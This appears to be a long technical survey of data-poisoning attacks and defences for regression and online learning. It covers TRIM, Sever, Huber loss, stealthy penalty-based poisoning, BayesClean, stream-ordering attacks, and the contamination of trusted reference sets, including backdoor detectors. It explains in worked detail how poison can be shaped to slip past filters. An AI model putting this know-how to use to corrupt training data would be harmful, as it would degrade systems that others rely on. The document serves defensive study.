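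A defender can make a loss filter harder to evade by training the preliminary model in a way the attacker is unlikely to predict, for example with a different loss from the one used for the final classifier. This protection depends on secrecy, so the defender should also test the filter against an attacker who knows the procedure and uses a strict loss limit. Tightening the filter's threshold can remove clean points instead of poisoned ones, because the clean points may have the highest losses after a successful attack. The defender can check for this by comparing the error at several thresholds on the trusted data used to set λ.

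## Stealthy poisoning of regression models and the defences it defeats

A regression model predicts a number, such as the interest rate on a loan or the right dose of a drug. The label can take any value in a range, and the attacker chooses it as freely as the features. A linear model predicts θᵀx plus a constant. The gap between a point's label and the model's prediction is called the residual, and training usually minimises the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared residuals.

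Regression data have no classes, so a defender cannot measure a point's distance from its class centroid. Most defences instead score each point by how well a trained model fits it, as the loss filter does for classifiers. They share that filter's weakness, because the model has itself been trained on the poisoned data.

### TRIM: keeping the best-fitted points

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, proposed a defence called TRIM. The defender has N points and believes that n of them are clean:

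1. Pick n points at random and fit the model to them.
2. Compute the residuals of all N points under this model, and keep the n points with the smallest.
3. Refit the model to those n points.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops falling.

A point discarded in one round can return in the next. The procedure always ends, and in the researchers' tests it did so within a few dozen rounds. However, it may end at a local minimum, where neither refitting the model nor choosing new points improves the result, although a better combination exists.

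The guarantee applies only to the best combination. Let L* be the loss of the clean model on the n clean points. TRIM could choose exactly those points, so the best subset has a total loss of at most nL*. It contains at most εn poisoned points, so at least (1 − ε)n of its points are clean. The average squared error on these clean points is at most L*/(1 − ε), or 1.25 times L* at ε = 20%. This holds for any data distribution and any poison, provided the defender knows n, finds the global optimum and has more clean points than poisoned ones.

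The guarantee leaves out up to εn clean points. Jagielski and colleagues argue that the error on a large clean subset should be close to the error on all the clean data. That would be true of a random subset, but this subset consists of the clean points that the poisoned model fits well.

Suppose 800 clean points have x = 0 and y = 0, and another 200 have x = 1, half with y = 0.9 and half with y = 1.1. The attacker adds 200 points at x = 1, y = 0. The best subset of 1,000 points is now the 800 clean points at x = 0 plus all the poison, because a flat line fits them perfectly. The guarantee holds, since the error on the 800 clean points in this subset is zero. But the MSE on all the clean data is 0.202, about 100 times the 0.002 that the clean model achieves.

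The attacks in the 2018 tests were designed without regard to TRIM and did not exploit this gap. They used gradients to adjust the poisoned points' features and labels to maximise the model's error, and on one dataset of house prices they raised the MSE of ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on squared weights) by a factor of 60. Given the true number of poisoned points, TRIM brought the MSE to within 1% of its unpoisoned value for every attack, model and dataset, with up to 20% of the data poisoned.

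Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, point out that a real defender would not know the poisoning rate. They poisoned three datasets at a rate of 4% and ran TRIM with guesses from 0% to 10%. Test error rose when the guess was too low, because poison stayed in the data, and when it was too high, because TRIM removed useful clean points.

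Their replacement, iTrim, runs TRIM with increasing guesses of how much of the data is poisoned and records the training loss after each. The loss falls steeply while poison remains and then levels off, so iTrim takes the first guess at which the loss has almost stopped falling. On data for dosing the blood thinner warfarin, 2% poison had raised the typical error from 8.49 to 11.07, and iTrim brought it back to 8.51. But the loss falls steeply only if the poison fits the model very badly. Their attack guaranteed a bad fit by taking real patients' features and moving the label to the far end of its permitted range.

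### Sever and the Huber loss

A poisoned point moves a model through its gradient, which for squared error is the residual multiplied by the features. To shift the weights far, the poisoned gradients have to be large and point in roughly the same direction. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, look for such a direction:

1. Train the model on all the remaining data.
2. Compute each point's gradient at the learned weights, and subtract the average gradient.
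3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most, using a singular-value decomposition.
4. Score each point by the squared length of its gradient along that direction.
5. Remove the points with the highest scores, and start again from step 1.

In the version with a guarantee, step 5 draws a random cut-off between zero and the highest score, and the procedure stops once the sum of the scores is small enough. The theorem assumes that the clean gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction, whatever the weights, and that their average is close to the true average gradient. With probability at least 9/10, Sever then returns weights at which the slope of the true loss is at most a constant times σ√ε, plus a small allowance for inexact training, where ε is the poisoned share of all the points. The bound does not grow with the number of features, which is its main advantage over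 simpler filters.

For linear regression, the theorem also requires noise that is independent of the features and a number of points that grows as d⁵/ε². With d = 88 features and ε = 10%, d⁵/ε² is about 500 billion, before any constant. This much data is sufficient but not necessary, and in practice Sever works with far less. On a drug-discovery dataset with 3,084 training points, the researchers added 10% poison designed to make the model predict zero for everything. Sever's test MSE was 1.42, against 1.51 to 2.33 for the other defences and 1.23 without poison. Most of the other defences did worse than no defence, because they mainly removed good points. The researchers used a simplified version of Sever that removes a fixed share of the points in each of four rounds, and they set that share using the true amount of poison.

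The Huber loss discards nothing. It limits the effect of large residuals in three steps:

1. Choose a threshold δ.
2. Give a point with residual r a loss of r²/2 if |r| is at most δ, and δ|r| − δ²/2 otherwise.
3. Choose the weights that minimise the total loss over all the points.

With Huber loss, a point's influence on the model stops growing with its residual once the residual exceeds a threshold δ. Peter Huber introduced the method in 1964 for estimating the centre of a set of measurements, and his guarantee assumes mostly normal errors with symmetric contamination. In regression, the capped residual is still multiplied by the point's features, so an attacker can also increase the point's influence by changing its features.

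This may explain why tests of the Huber loss gave conflicting results. It worked almost perfectly against the attack of Müller and colleagues, which changes only labels, with the error on the warfarin data rising only from 8.40 to 8.46. Against the attacks of Jagielski and colleagues, in which the attacker also chooses the features, its MSE on the house price data was 3.28 times that of undefended ridge regression.

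### A penalty in place of a feasible set

All three defences expect poison to have unusually large residuals or gradients. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, some of whom also studied relearned regularisation, designed poison that does not. Koh and colleagues had required every poisoned point to lie inside a particular filter's feasible set. The 2026 attack drops that requirement and lets the attacker trade damage against the risk of detection:

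maximise α L(θ̂; D_val) − (1 − α) R(D_p),

where D_val is again a clean validation set and R is a penalty for conspicuous points. With α = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and with α near 0 almost only about stealth. Features and labels must still stay within their permitted ranges.

To define R, the attacker trains a model on the clean data and measures σ, the standard deviation of its residuals. Shifting that model's predictions up by σ and down by σ gives two parallel models, and R is the product of the poison's losses under the two. For a single point with residual r under the clean model, this works out as

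R = ¼(r² − σ²)².

The penalty R is zero when the point lies exactly σ above or below the clean model's prediction. It is 9 times as large for a point 2σ away as for a point on the prediction, and 64 times as large for a point 3σ away. The paper describes R as penalising points near the edges of this band, but the attacker minimises R, so the formula draws points towards the edges. With normally distributed errors, about 32% of honest points lie further than σ from the prediction, so the poison is well hidden among them.

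Penalising the poison's loss under the clean model instead would pull every point onto the prediction, where it does the least harm. The product leaves useful positions between the two extremes. It also favours keeping a whole batch of poisoned points on one side of the prediction. If half the points are σ above it and half σ below, the penalty is four times as large as when all of them are on it.

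The attacker has to rescale the two objectives before adding them, because damage is a squared error while the penalty R is a product of two squared errors. Doubling every label, for example by measuring a loan's interest rate in different units, would multiply the damage by 4 and the penalty by 16, so the same α would balance them differently. In an illustration without rescaling, the poison jumped from extreme positions at α = 1 to inconspicuous ones at α = 0.6, with no intermediate positions.

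Carnerero-Cano and colleagues divide R by the largest value it reaches in a run with α = 1. They can't find the maximum damage in the same way, because it depends on the poison already in place. Instead, they divide the damage by the validation loss just before they add each new batch of poison. After rescaling, the poison moves gradually as α changes. The validation loss is only a convenient reference value, so α = 0.5 doesn't mean that damage and stealth matter equally in any absolute sense.

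The attack formula does not take any defence into account. The attacker needs the clean training data, a validation set and the type of model, and relies on the defences sharing one assumption about what poisoned data looks like, even though their rules differ. The results therefore show how the defences perform against an attacker who has not studied them. An attacker who had studied them could probably do more damage.

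### Are a filter's own constraints intractable?

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues justify the penalty partly by saying that some attacks with hard constraints taken from a particular defence are intractable, and they cite Koh and colleagues as an example. Koh and colleagues do call their full bilevel problem intractable to solve exactly, but the filters' constraints don't cause this. Once the filter parameters are fixed, the sphere, slab, loss and singular-value filters each accept a convex set of points, and the KKT attack did serious damage in seconds under such constraints.

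The penalty doesn't remove the bilevel structure either. The 2026 paper describes its problem as strongly NP-hard and uses gradient steps to look for a local solution. Costa and colleagues mention that Guedes-Ayala and others, in 2025 work on ridge regression, solved only toy examples to global optimality. They attribute the difficulty to the variables of the defender's training problem, which have no natural bounds. Others have kept hard limits on a small scale. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) gives the attacker a fixed budget for changing the labels in a training set of 100 points, and the resulting poison also works on separate test data.

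For regression, the answer depends on the defence. If the attacker fixes a reference model θ, then requiring a residual of at most τ means

−τ ≤ y − θᵀx ≤ τ,

which is linear in the features and the label together. An attacker could therefore impose a good imitation of TRIM's cut-off as a convex constraint, just as Koh and colleagues did for the loss filter with decoy parameters. Sever is harder. Its score contains the residual multiplied by a weighted sum of the features, and limiting the size of such a product gives a region that is not convex, even when the model and the direction are fixed.

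The claim is stronger when there is more poison. The convex cases used ε of 3% or less, and a fixed filter is a good approximation at that level. TRIM chooses a new subset for each set of poison, and an attacker who supplies a third of the data can change that choice completely. With a penalty based on the clean model, the attacker doesn't have to predict which points TRIM will keep, but has no guarantee that it will keep any of the poison.

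### Defences that do worse than nothing

The 2026 experiments used four datasets:

| Dataset | Predicted quantity | Training points | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | Interest rate | 3,361 | 88 |
| Heart Disease | Heart disease | 1,599 | 28 |
| Boston Housing | House price | 253 | 13 |
| Appliances | Energy use | 9,868 | 16 |

The researchers attacked linear regression on all four datasets and small neural networks with two hidden layers on the first two. They averaged the results over ten random splits of the data. They set the regularisation strength to zero because cross-validation had chosen a value too low to matter.

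This study counts poison as a share of all the training points, up to 45%, which is an ε of 82% in the terms used for the classifiers. Each batch contains 7.5% of the data, so the smallest attack corresponds to an ε of about 8%, nearly three times the largest budget in the main experiments of Koh and colleagues. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues justify such large attacks with the example of industrial sensors. A company often buys many devices from one supplier, and an attacker who can break into one can break into the rest with little extra effort. Jagielski and colleagues stopped at 20% and argued that learning an accurate model from more heavily poisoned data may not be feasible.

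The measure of success is the defence gain, the percentage by which a defence lowers the test error of the poisoned model:

gain = 100 × (error without the defence − error with it) / error without the defence.

If the error is 0.20 without a defence and 0.15 with one, the gain is 25%. If the defence raises the error to 0.30, the gain is −50%. A stealthy attack leaves the error without a defence relatively low, so a modest increase from the defence can produce a large negative gain.

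With α = 1, some defences helped only when poison made up a small share of the data, for example below 15%, and did harm above that. With α = 0.1, most defences had a negative gain, so the defender would have done better to train on all the data. The Huber loss performed poorly at every α on every dataset except Appliances. The neural networks were harder to defend than linear regression on the Loan data, and the attacks also seemed to damage them more when there was no defence.

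It may seem odd that a defence should fail against an attacker who makes no effort to hide. A calculation using the setting of the paper's own illustrations shows how it happens. Honest points have a single feature spread evenly between −5 and 5, and their labels are 0.8x plus noise with a standard deviation of 1.2. Suppose the attacker puts all the poison at x = 5, either 1.2 or 10 units below the honest line, and the defender fits a line to everything:

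| Share of poison | Distance below honest line | Rise in MSE on honest data | Residual of poison | Average residual of honest points near x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 2% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 30% | 1.2 | 10% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 10% | 10 | 160% | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| 30% | 10 | 690% | 3.7 | 6.3 |

At 10% poisoning, the distant poison has by far the largest residuals, and a filter can remove it. At 30%, the poison has pulled the line so far down that clean points on the right fit worse than the poison does. A filter that discards the points with the largest residuals removes these clean points first, which makes the next fit worse. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suspect that TRIM fails for this reason, but leave it to future work to confirm. In their illustration, TRIM began to miss poison at about 24%, although they had given it the exact number of poisoned points.

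The table also shows that stealthier poison does less damage. Poison 1.2 units from the line, where R is zero, is hard to detect at either share, but it raises the error by only 10% even when it makes up 30% of the data. The undefended error was also lower for smaller values of α on the real datasets.

The discard quota used in the experiments makes the defences look worse. Because the attacks went up to 45%, the researchers set the defences that need a fixed quota to discard 40% of the data at every level of poison. When only 7.5% of the data is poisoned, even a perfect ranking would discard about 35% of the honest points. Müller and colleagues had already shown that overestimating the amount of poison in this way raises the error, so some of the negative gains probably come from losing honest data rather than failing to recognise poison. A defender who doesn't know how much poison to expect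 does face this problem, but the experiments do not include iTrim, which was designed to solve it.

### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a defence of their own, BayesClean, that needs no quota. It uses Bayesian linear regression, which learns a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single best set. Its prediction for a point x has a mean and a variance,

variance = s² + xᵀΣx,

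where s² is the estimated noise in the labels and Σ describes the remaining uncertainty about the weights. The defence works as follows:

1. Fit the Bayesian model to all the data, estimating s² and the strength of regularisation along the way.
2. Compute the predicted mean and standard deviation for every training point.
3. Accept points whose labels lie within 0.5 standard deviations of the mean.
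4. Flag points between 0.5 and 1.5 standard deviations for inspection, and reject those further away.

In the experiments the researchers rejected the flagged points too. (The printed rule compares the size of the label with the size of the mean plus 0.5 or 1.5 standard deviations. If the mean is −2 and the standard deviation is 1, it would reject a label of exactly −2, so this is presumably a slip for the interval described in the text.)

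The idea is that poison which disagrees with the honest data increases the residuals and so raises s², which widens the interval as the attack grows and lets the defence adapt without an estimate of the poisoned fraction. Uncertainty about the weights, xᵀΣx, widens the interval much less. Its average over the training points can't exceed s² times the number of weights divided by the number of points, which is about 3% of s² on Loan and 6% on Boston Housing. On these datasets BayesClean is therefore close to a single cut at half the estimated noise level, and it differs from TRIM mainly in how it sets the cut-off.

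Besides TRIM and Sever, the comparison included Proda, which fits models to many small groups of points and keeps the one with the lowest error on its best-fitted points, and DUTI, which uses a small set of trusted data. BayesClean was competitive with the other defences at low poisoned fractions with α = 1. When poison exceeded about 20% to 30% of all the data (an ε of 25% to 43%), it beat most of them, including against stealthy attacks, and its gain sometimes rose as the attacker added more poison. DUTI also did well, except on Boston Housing, where it had only eight trusted points. The pattern was similar for neural networks, although some gains were still negative.

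BayesClean needs little computation for data of this size. When points outnumber features, its running time grows with the number of points times the square of the number of features. Its bigger drawback is that it discards many honest points. If the errors are normally distributed, only 38% of honest points lie within half a standard deviation of the prediction, so on unpoisoned data BayesClean would discard about 62%. Its thresholds therefore set an implicit quota, which is higher than the 40% imposed on its rivals. The linear model is also a limitation when the defender wants to train a neural network, because honest points that follow a curve can look like errors.

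The researchers did not test BayesClean against an attacker who knows about it, and their tests may have favoured it. Their penalty draws poison towards a distance of σ from the clean prediction, while BayesClean accepts only points within half its own estimate of the standard deviation. If the attack is too small to move the model or inflate that estimate, BayesClean rejects poison at distance σ.

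An informed attacker could aim for 0.4σ instead. In linear regression the added error grows with the square of the distance, so the same number of points would do only 16% of the damage, and BayesClean would still have helped. But the attacker could also widen the interval that BayesClean accepts. If 1% of the data lay 20σ from the prediction, half above and half below, the estimated standard deviation would rise to about 2.2σ. BayesClean would reject those extreme points but accept other poison as far as 1.1σ away. Limits on the range of labels might prevent this. A defender could also refit the model after each round of rejections, which the published algorithm does not do.

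## Filters fitted on clean data when training data arrive in a stream

A defender can stop an attacker from moving the filter by fitting it on data the attacker cannot change. The attacker's points then have no effect on the class centroids, so the feasible set is fixed and the attacker can't rotate the slab. This is the closest practical equivalent of the oracle filter. Wang and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, studied this defence for models that learn from a stream of examples. In a stream, the attacker can also exploit the order of the points, because it affects the final model.

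### How small steps add up

In online gradient descent, the learner adjusts the weights slightly after each example and moves on to the next. With the logistic loss, the update is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η yx / (1 + exp(yθₜᵀx)),

where the learning rate η sets the size of the steps. As in ordinary logistic regression, badly fitted points pull hardest and well-fitted points hardly pull at all.

An invented example shows why a fixed filter can still fail. Suppose each honest point has one feature equal to its label, η is 0.01 and the weight starts at 0. After 8,000 honest points, the weight is about 4.3. The attacker then submits points at −1 labelled +1, which the filter is loose enough to accept. Each one lowers the weight by less than 0.01, but about 530 in a row bring it down to zero, and a few more make the model wrong on every honest point. So few are enough because honest points had almost stopped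 changing the weight, and at 4.3 one more would raise it by only 0.0001.

If the same 530 points came first, the honest points would undo the damage. If the defender trained on all 8,530 points at once, the weight would be about 2.7 and the model would make no mistakes on honest data.

### Attackers who use the order of the stream

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) measured how much the order of the training data matters. A semi-online attacker wants the final model to be bad, while a fully-online attacker wants high error throughout the stream, for example when a model predicts share prices while it is still learning. In both cases the attacker knows the whole stream and may alter a limited number of its 400 points, keeping every feature between −1 and 1. This range is a fixed feasible set, but a much looser one than a sphere or slab.

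The attackers chose the altered points using gradients computed backwards through all the later updates. The best attack that took account of the order of the data did better than a simple label-flipping attack and an attack designed for ordinary training, which put its points at random positions in the stream.

Semi-online attackers changed points near the end of the stream when the learning rate was constant or fell slowly. They changed points at the start when it fell quickly, because later steps were too small to undo the damage. Learners with quickly falling rates were also the most vulnerable. Wang and Chaudhuri suggested averaging the learner's weights over the second half of the stream, so that no small group of points matters too much, but they did not test this.

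### When a fixed filter leaves too little room

In the 2019 theory, a semi-online attacker wants the learner to end up at a target model θ*. Each accepted point moves the weights in the direction of yx under the logistic update, so the attacker's chances depend on which directions the filter allows.

In the one-feature example, honest points labelled +1 lie at 1 and those labelled −1 lie at −1. If the sphere filter's radius is below 1, poison cannot lower the weight, because every point the filter accepts raises it. With a radius of 2, the attacker can place points at −1 and needs about 530. With a radius of 1.1, the attacker can place points no further than −0.1 and needs about 7,900, almost as many as there are honest points.

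Wang and Chaudhuri proved general versions of these cases:

- **Hard for the attacker.** If the feasible set lies inside a convex region that contains no vector yx pointing from the starting model towards θ*, no number of poisoned points can produce θ*. A sphere filter achieves this if both centroids are on the safe side and the radius is too small to reach across.
- **Easy for the attacker.** If the filter accepts short vectors pointing towards θ*, each poisoned point can close at least a fixed share of the remaining distance. The number needed then grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. This happens whenever the sphere's radius is larger than the distance from the origin to either centroid.
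- **Intermediate.** If the filter accepts vectors in the right direction but not short ones, the attack may be quick, slow or impossible.

The slab filter has similar conditions, with distances measured along the line between the centroids. A filter that limits only the length of x always accepts short vectors, so it is always in the easy category. "Easy" describes how the number of points grows, so the number itself can still be large. This number is roughly proportional to 1/(ηR) when the limit R on length is small, which is why a radius of 1.1 gives so much protection in the example.

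A one-feature case from the study's appendix illustrates the intermediate category. The weight is 0.5, the target is 1 and η is 1.

| Points the filter accepts, all labelled +1 | Poisoned points needed |
|---|---|
| Any value up to 10 | 1 (at about 1.63) |
| Only 10 | At least 8 |
| Only 20 | At least 551 |
| Only 2.5 | Impossible |

Larger points are less useful here because the model already fits them well, so they barely change the weight. In the last row, a single point moves the weight past the target to about 1.06, and no accepted point can bring it back. Missing the target in this way hardly protects the defender, since weights of 1 and 1.06 give the same predictions. The sphere filter's guarantee in the hard category is stronger, because no set of accepted points can bring the model closer to the target than it was at the start. However, the guarantee covers only one target at a time,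 and an attacker who only wants a high error can choose another.

### The 2019 experiments

Wang and Chaudhuri set aside clean data for fitting the filters and added the poison to the end of a separate clean stream:

| Dataset | Features | Clean points for the filter | Clean points in the stream | Poisoned points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 9 | 100 | 400 | 80 |
| IMDB | 100 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 200 |
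| MNIST-1-7 | 784 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST, bags or sandals | 784 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 100 |

The poisoned fraction was 2% or less except on the Breast Cancer dataset, where it was at least 20%. The researchers compressed each IMDB review to 100 features and centred all the data, so the origin lay between the classes. In most attacks, the target was the best available model with the sign of every weight reversed.

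The researchers tried three attacks designed for streams. The first submitted points on the straight line towards the target. The second chose, at each step, whichever accepted point brought the model closest to the target. The third was the 2018 gradient attack. All three were effective, and the gradient attack usually did the most damage. The concentrated attack of Koh and colleagues mostly failed, even though the researchers tried many orderings of its points and reported the best.

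The filters performed much as the theory predicted. The length limit was weak except at very strict settings. The sphere filter blocked the attacks at low thresholds but let them through as its threshold rose. The slab filter showed the same pattern on IMDB but withstood the attacks on the other three datasets at almost every threshold. Accuracy was usually highest at moderate settings, because strict filters discarded most of the clean data and loose ones let in the poisoned data.

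The slab's success is specific to the conditions in which its thresholds were tested, with small poisoning budgets and a learner that made one pass over the data. Its weakness on IMDB is consistent with the damage that Steinhardt and colleagues did there despite an oracle filter.

A later version of the study added fully online attackers who supplied 10% or 20% of the stream. The slab filter again kept the error low. The sphere filter usually kept it below the attacker's share of the stream, while the length limit allowed high error.

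The later version also proved that having more features can greatly increase the damage. With one feature, as in the example above but with η = 1, an attacker who can use points at −1 labelled +1 causes at most about one mistake per poisoned point. In an example with 10,000 features, each honest point involves only one of them. The attacker adds one poisoned point after every ten honest ones, spreading it over 1,000 features whose weights are not yet negative. The poisoned point's length is no greater than an honest point's, but it lowers the sum of the weights by at least 15.8, while ten honest points raise the sum by at most 5.2. In a stream with one million honest points, the 100,000 poisoned ones cause at least 500,000 mistakes with a probability above 99%.

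### Certificates against an attacker who reacts

The 2019 theory shows when an attacker cannot reach a chosen target, but it doesn't bound the damage when some attack is possible. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) computes such a bound for an attacker who sees the current model before choosing each poisoned point. At every step, the learner receives a poisoned point with probability ε and a clean one otherwise, so ε here is a share of all the points. The attacker can choose any point in a fixed permitted set and tries to maximise the model's long-run average loss.

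Each choice affects the damage now and the model from which the next step starts. To account for both, the researchers pick a function V that gives every possible model θ a score. They then compute

B = max over θ and permitted z of [ℓ(θ) + E V(θ′) − V(θ)],

where ℓ(θ) is the attacker's gain, z is the poisoned point and θ′ is the model after the next update. E averages over the clean data and over whether the next point is poisoned. By this definition, the loss at each step is at most B plus the expected fall in V. If V is bounded, its rises and falls cancel out over a long run, so the average loss can't exceed B. This holds for any bounded V, and a good choice gives a lower bound.

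Suppose a learner tracks the average of clean numbers whose true mean is 0, moving a small share η of the way towards each new number. The attacker supplies 3% of the numbers and can choose any value from −10 to 10. With squared error as the loss and V(θ) = θ²/η, the expression in brackets is at most about 0.6θ − θ² for positive θ, which has a maximum of 0.09 at θ = 0.3. An attacker who always submits 10 pushes the estimate to about 0.3, where the squared error is 0.09, so no better bound is possible.

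For linear classifiers with the hinge loss, Bose and colleagues use a quadratic V and points of length at most 1. Regularisation shrinks the weights slightly at every step, so the effect of old poison fades and the weight vector's length never exceeds 1/λ. The exact maximisation is difficult because it depends on which clean points have margins below 1. Bose and colleagues let these yes-or-no conditions take fractional values and replace products of unknowns with linear constraints. This makes the problem convex, and the bound remains valid but becomes looser.

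The certificate then helps the defender choose the learning rate and λ. Because the clean distribution is unknown in advance, the researchers use similar tasks and minimise

average loss without an attack + κ × average certificate,

where κ sets how much robustness matters. To prepare for telling 1s from 7s, for instance, they tried 25 combinations of settings on other pairs of digits, such as 4 and 9.

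They tested the method on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with ε from 1% to 5%. They also tested it on HelpSteer, a collection of rated chatbot answers, where the linear model predicted how helpful or correct an answer was. The losses from three simple attacks were always below the certificates, as they should be if the bounds are valid. Poor settings produced both higher certificates and more successful attacks. It is unclear how loose the bounds are, because a stronger attack might come closer to them.

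A separate experiment on estimating averages with 20 features is less convincing. The defence added random noise to each update, and the researchers report that this greatly reduced the error under attack. But in their printed equations, noise increases both the ordinary error and the certificate, so adding no noise would be best.

These certificates are compatible with the 2019 finding that a limit on length is weak except at very strict settings, because the 2019 attacker could put all the poison at the end of the stream. The 2025 attacker gets random positions, and clean points keep pulling the model back. The 2025 bound therefore suits a system with many users, a few of them malicious, but not one that an attacker can flood just before the model goes into use. The bound covers only linear models, and the researchers reduced every dataset to its 30 most variable directions. They didn't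 include a sphere or slab filter, which would shrink the permitted set and might lower the bound.

### What a trusted reference set costs

A fixed filter's protection depends entirely on the data used to fit it. Wang and Chaudhuri tested filters when the attacker can poison that data too. Against the sphere filter, the attacker adds copies of one point that pulls a centroid towards the origin, which puts the filter in the easy category. If the attacker's points can be five times as far from the origin as the centroid is, adding one for every five clean points of that class moves the centroid to the origin. At this level of contamination, the sphere filter failed completely on every dataset except Breast Cancer. The slab filter was more robust. On each dataset, some threshold still gave high accuracy, but a defender would need clean validation data to find it.

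Other defences can be far more sensitive to contamination of their trusted data. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested five defences, most of them against backdoors, with contaminated trusted sets. One detector caught 99.95% of poisoned images when all 100 of its trusted images were clean, but only 3.11% when one was poisoned. A method for removing backdoors let the attack succeed 13% of the time with 1,000 clean trusted images, and 82% of the time when eight of them were poisoned.

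Picking out a clean set from untrusted data is also difficult. Zeng and colleagues found that people were good but not perfect at spotting wrong labels, and did little better than chance when the attacker had changed only the features. Choosing the images closest to their class average, which is the sphere filter's rule, was also unreliable. Under one label-flipping attack, 92% of the chosen images were clean, compared with 83% for a random choice, but under a standard backdoor attack only 63% were clean, compared with 67% at random. Their own method searches for a split of the data in which a model trained on one part does badly on the other. It selected only clean images under a wide range of attacks, but it relies on poison being distributed differently from clean data.

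The amount of clean data needed depends on the defence. Zeng and colleagues report that less than 1% of the dataset can be enough for some backdoor defences, whereas the 2019 filters used clean sets equal to between 12.5% and 50% of the clean stream. The slab filter needs more data when there are many features, because it has to estimate the direction of the line between the class centroids. In the earlier invented data, which had 784 features of standard deviation 1 and centroids 5 units apart, random error typically turns this line by about 20 degrees with 500 clean points per class, and by nearly 50 degrees with 50 per class.

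Even a large, clean set goes out of date. Network traffic, for example, changes with the time of day and the programs in use, so a fixed filter gradually starts to reject honest data. The defender can update the filter with newly accepted points, but this lets the attacker move it again. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) calculates how far the attacker can move a filter that accepts points within a radius r of the average of n earlier points, if every poisoned point is placed on the edge. If the filter keeps every accepted point, i poisoned points move its centre by at most r ln(1 + i/n). If it keeps only a fixed number of points, so that it can adapt, they can move it by ri/n. With n = 1,000, moving the centre by three radii takes about 19,000 poisoned points if the filter keeps every point, but only 3,000 if it keeps a fixed number.

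These figures assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. If clean points also arrive and the filter accepts them all, they pull the centre back. In Kloft and Laskov's model, the average shift then levels off at εr, the same limit as in the earlier one-dimensional example, with ε again measured relative to the clean points. A defender who expects small attacks can therefore update the filter from the stream at little risk, as long as the attacker can't dominate the traffic long enough to replace most of the stored points. Against larger attacks, the defender needs a regular supply of newly verified data.
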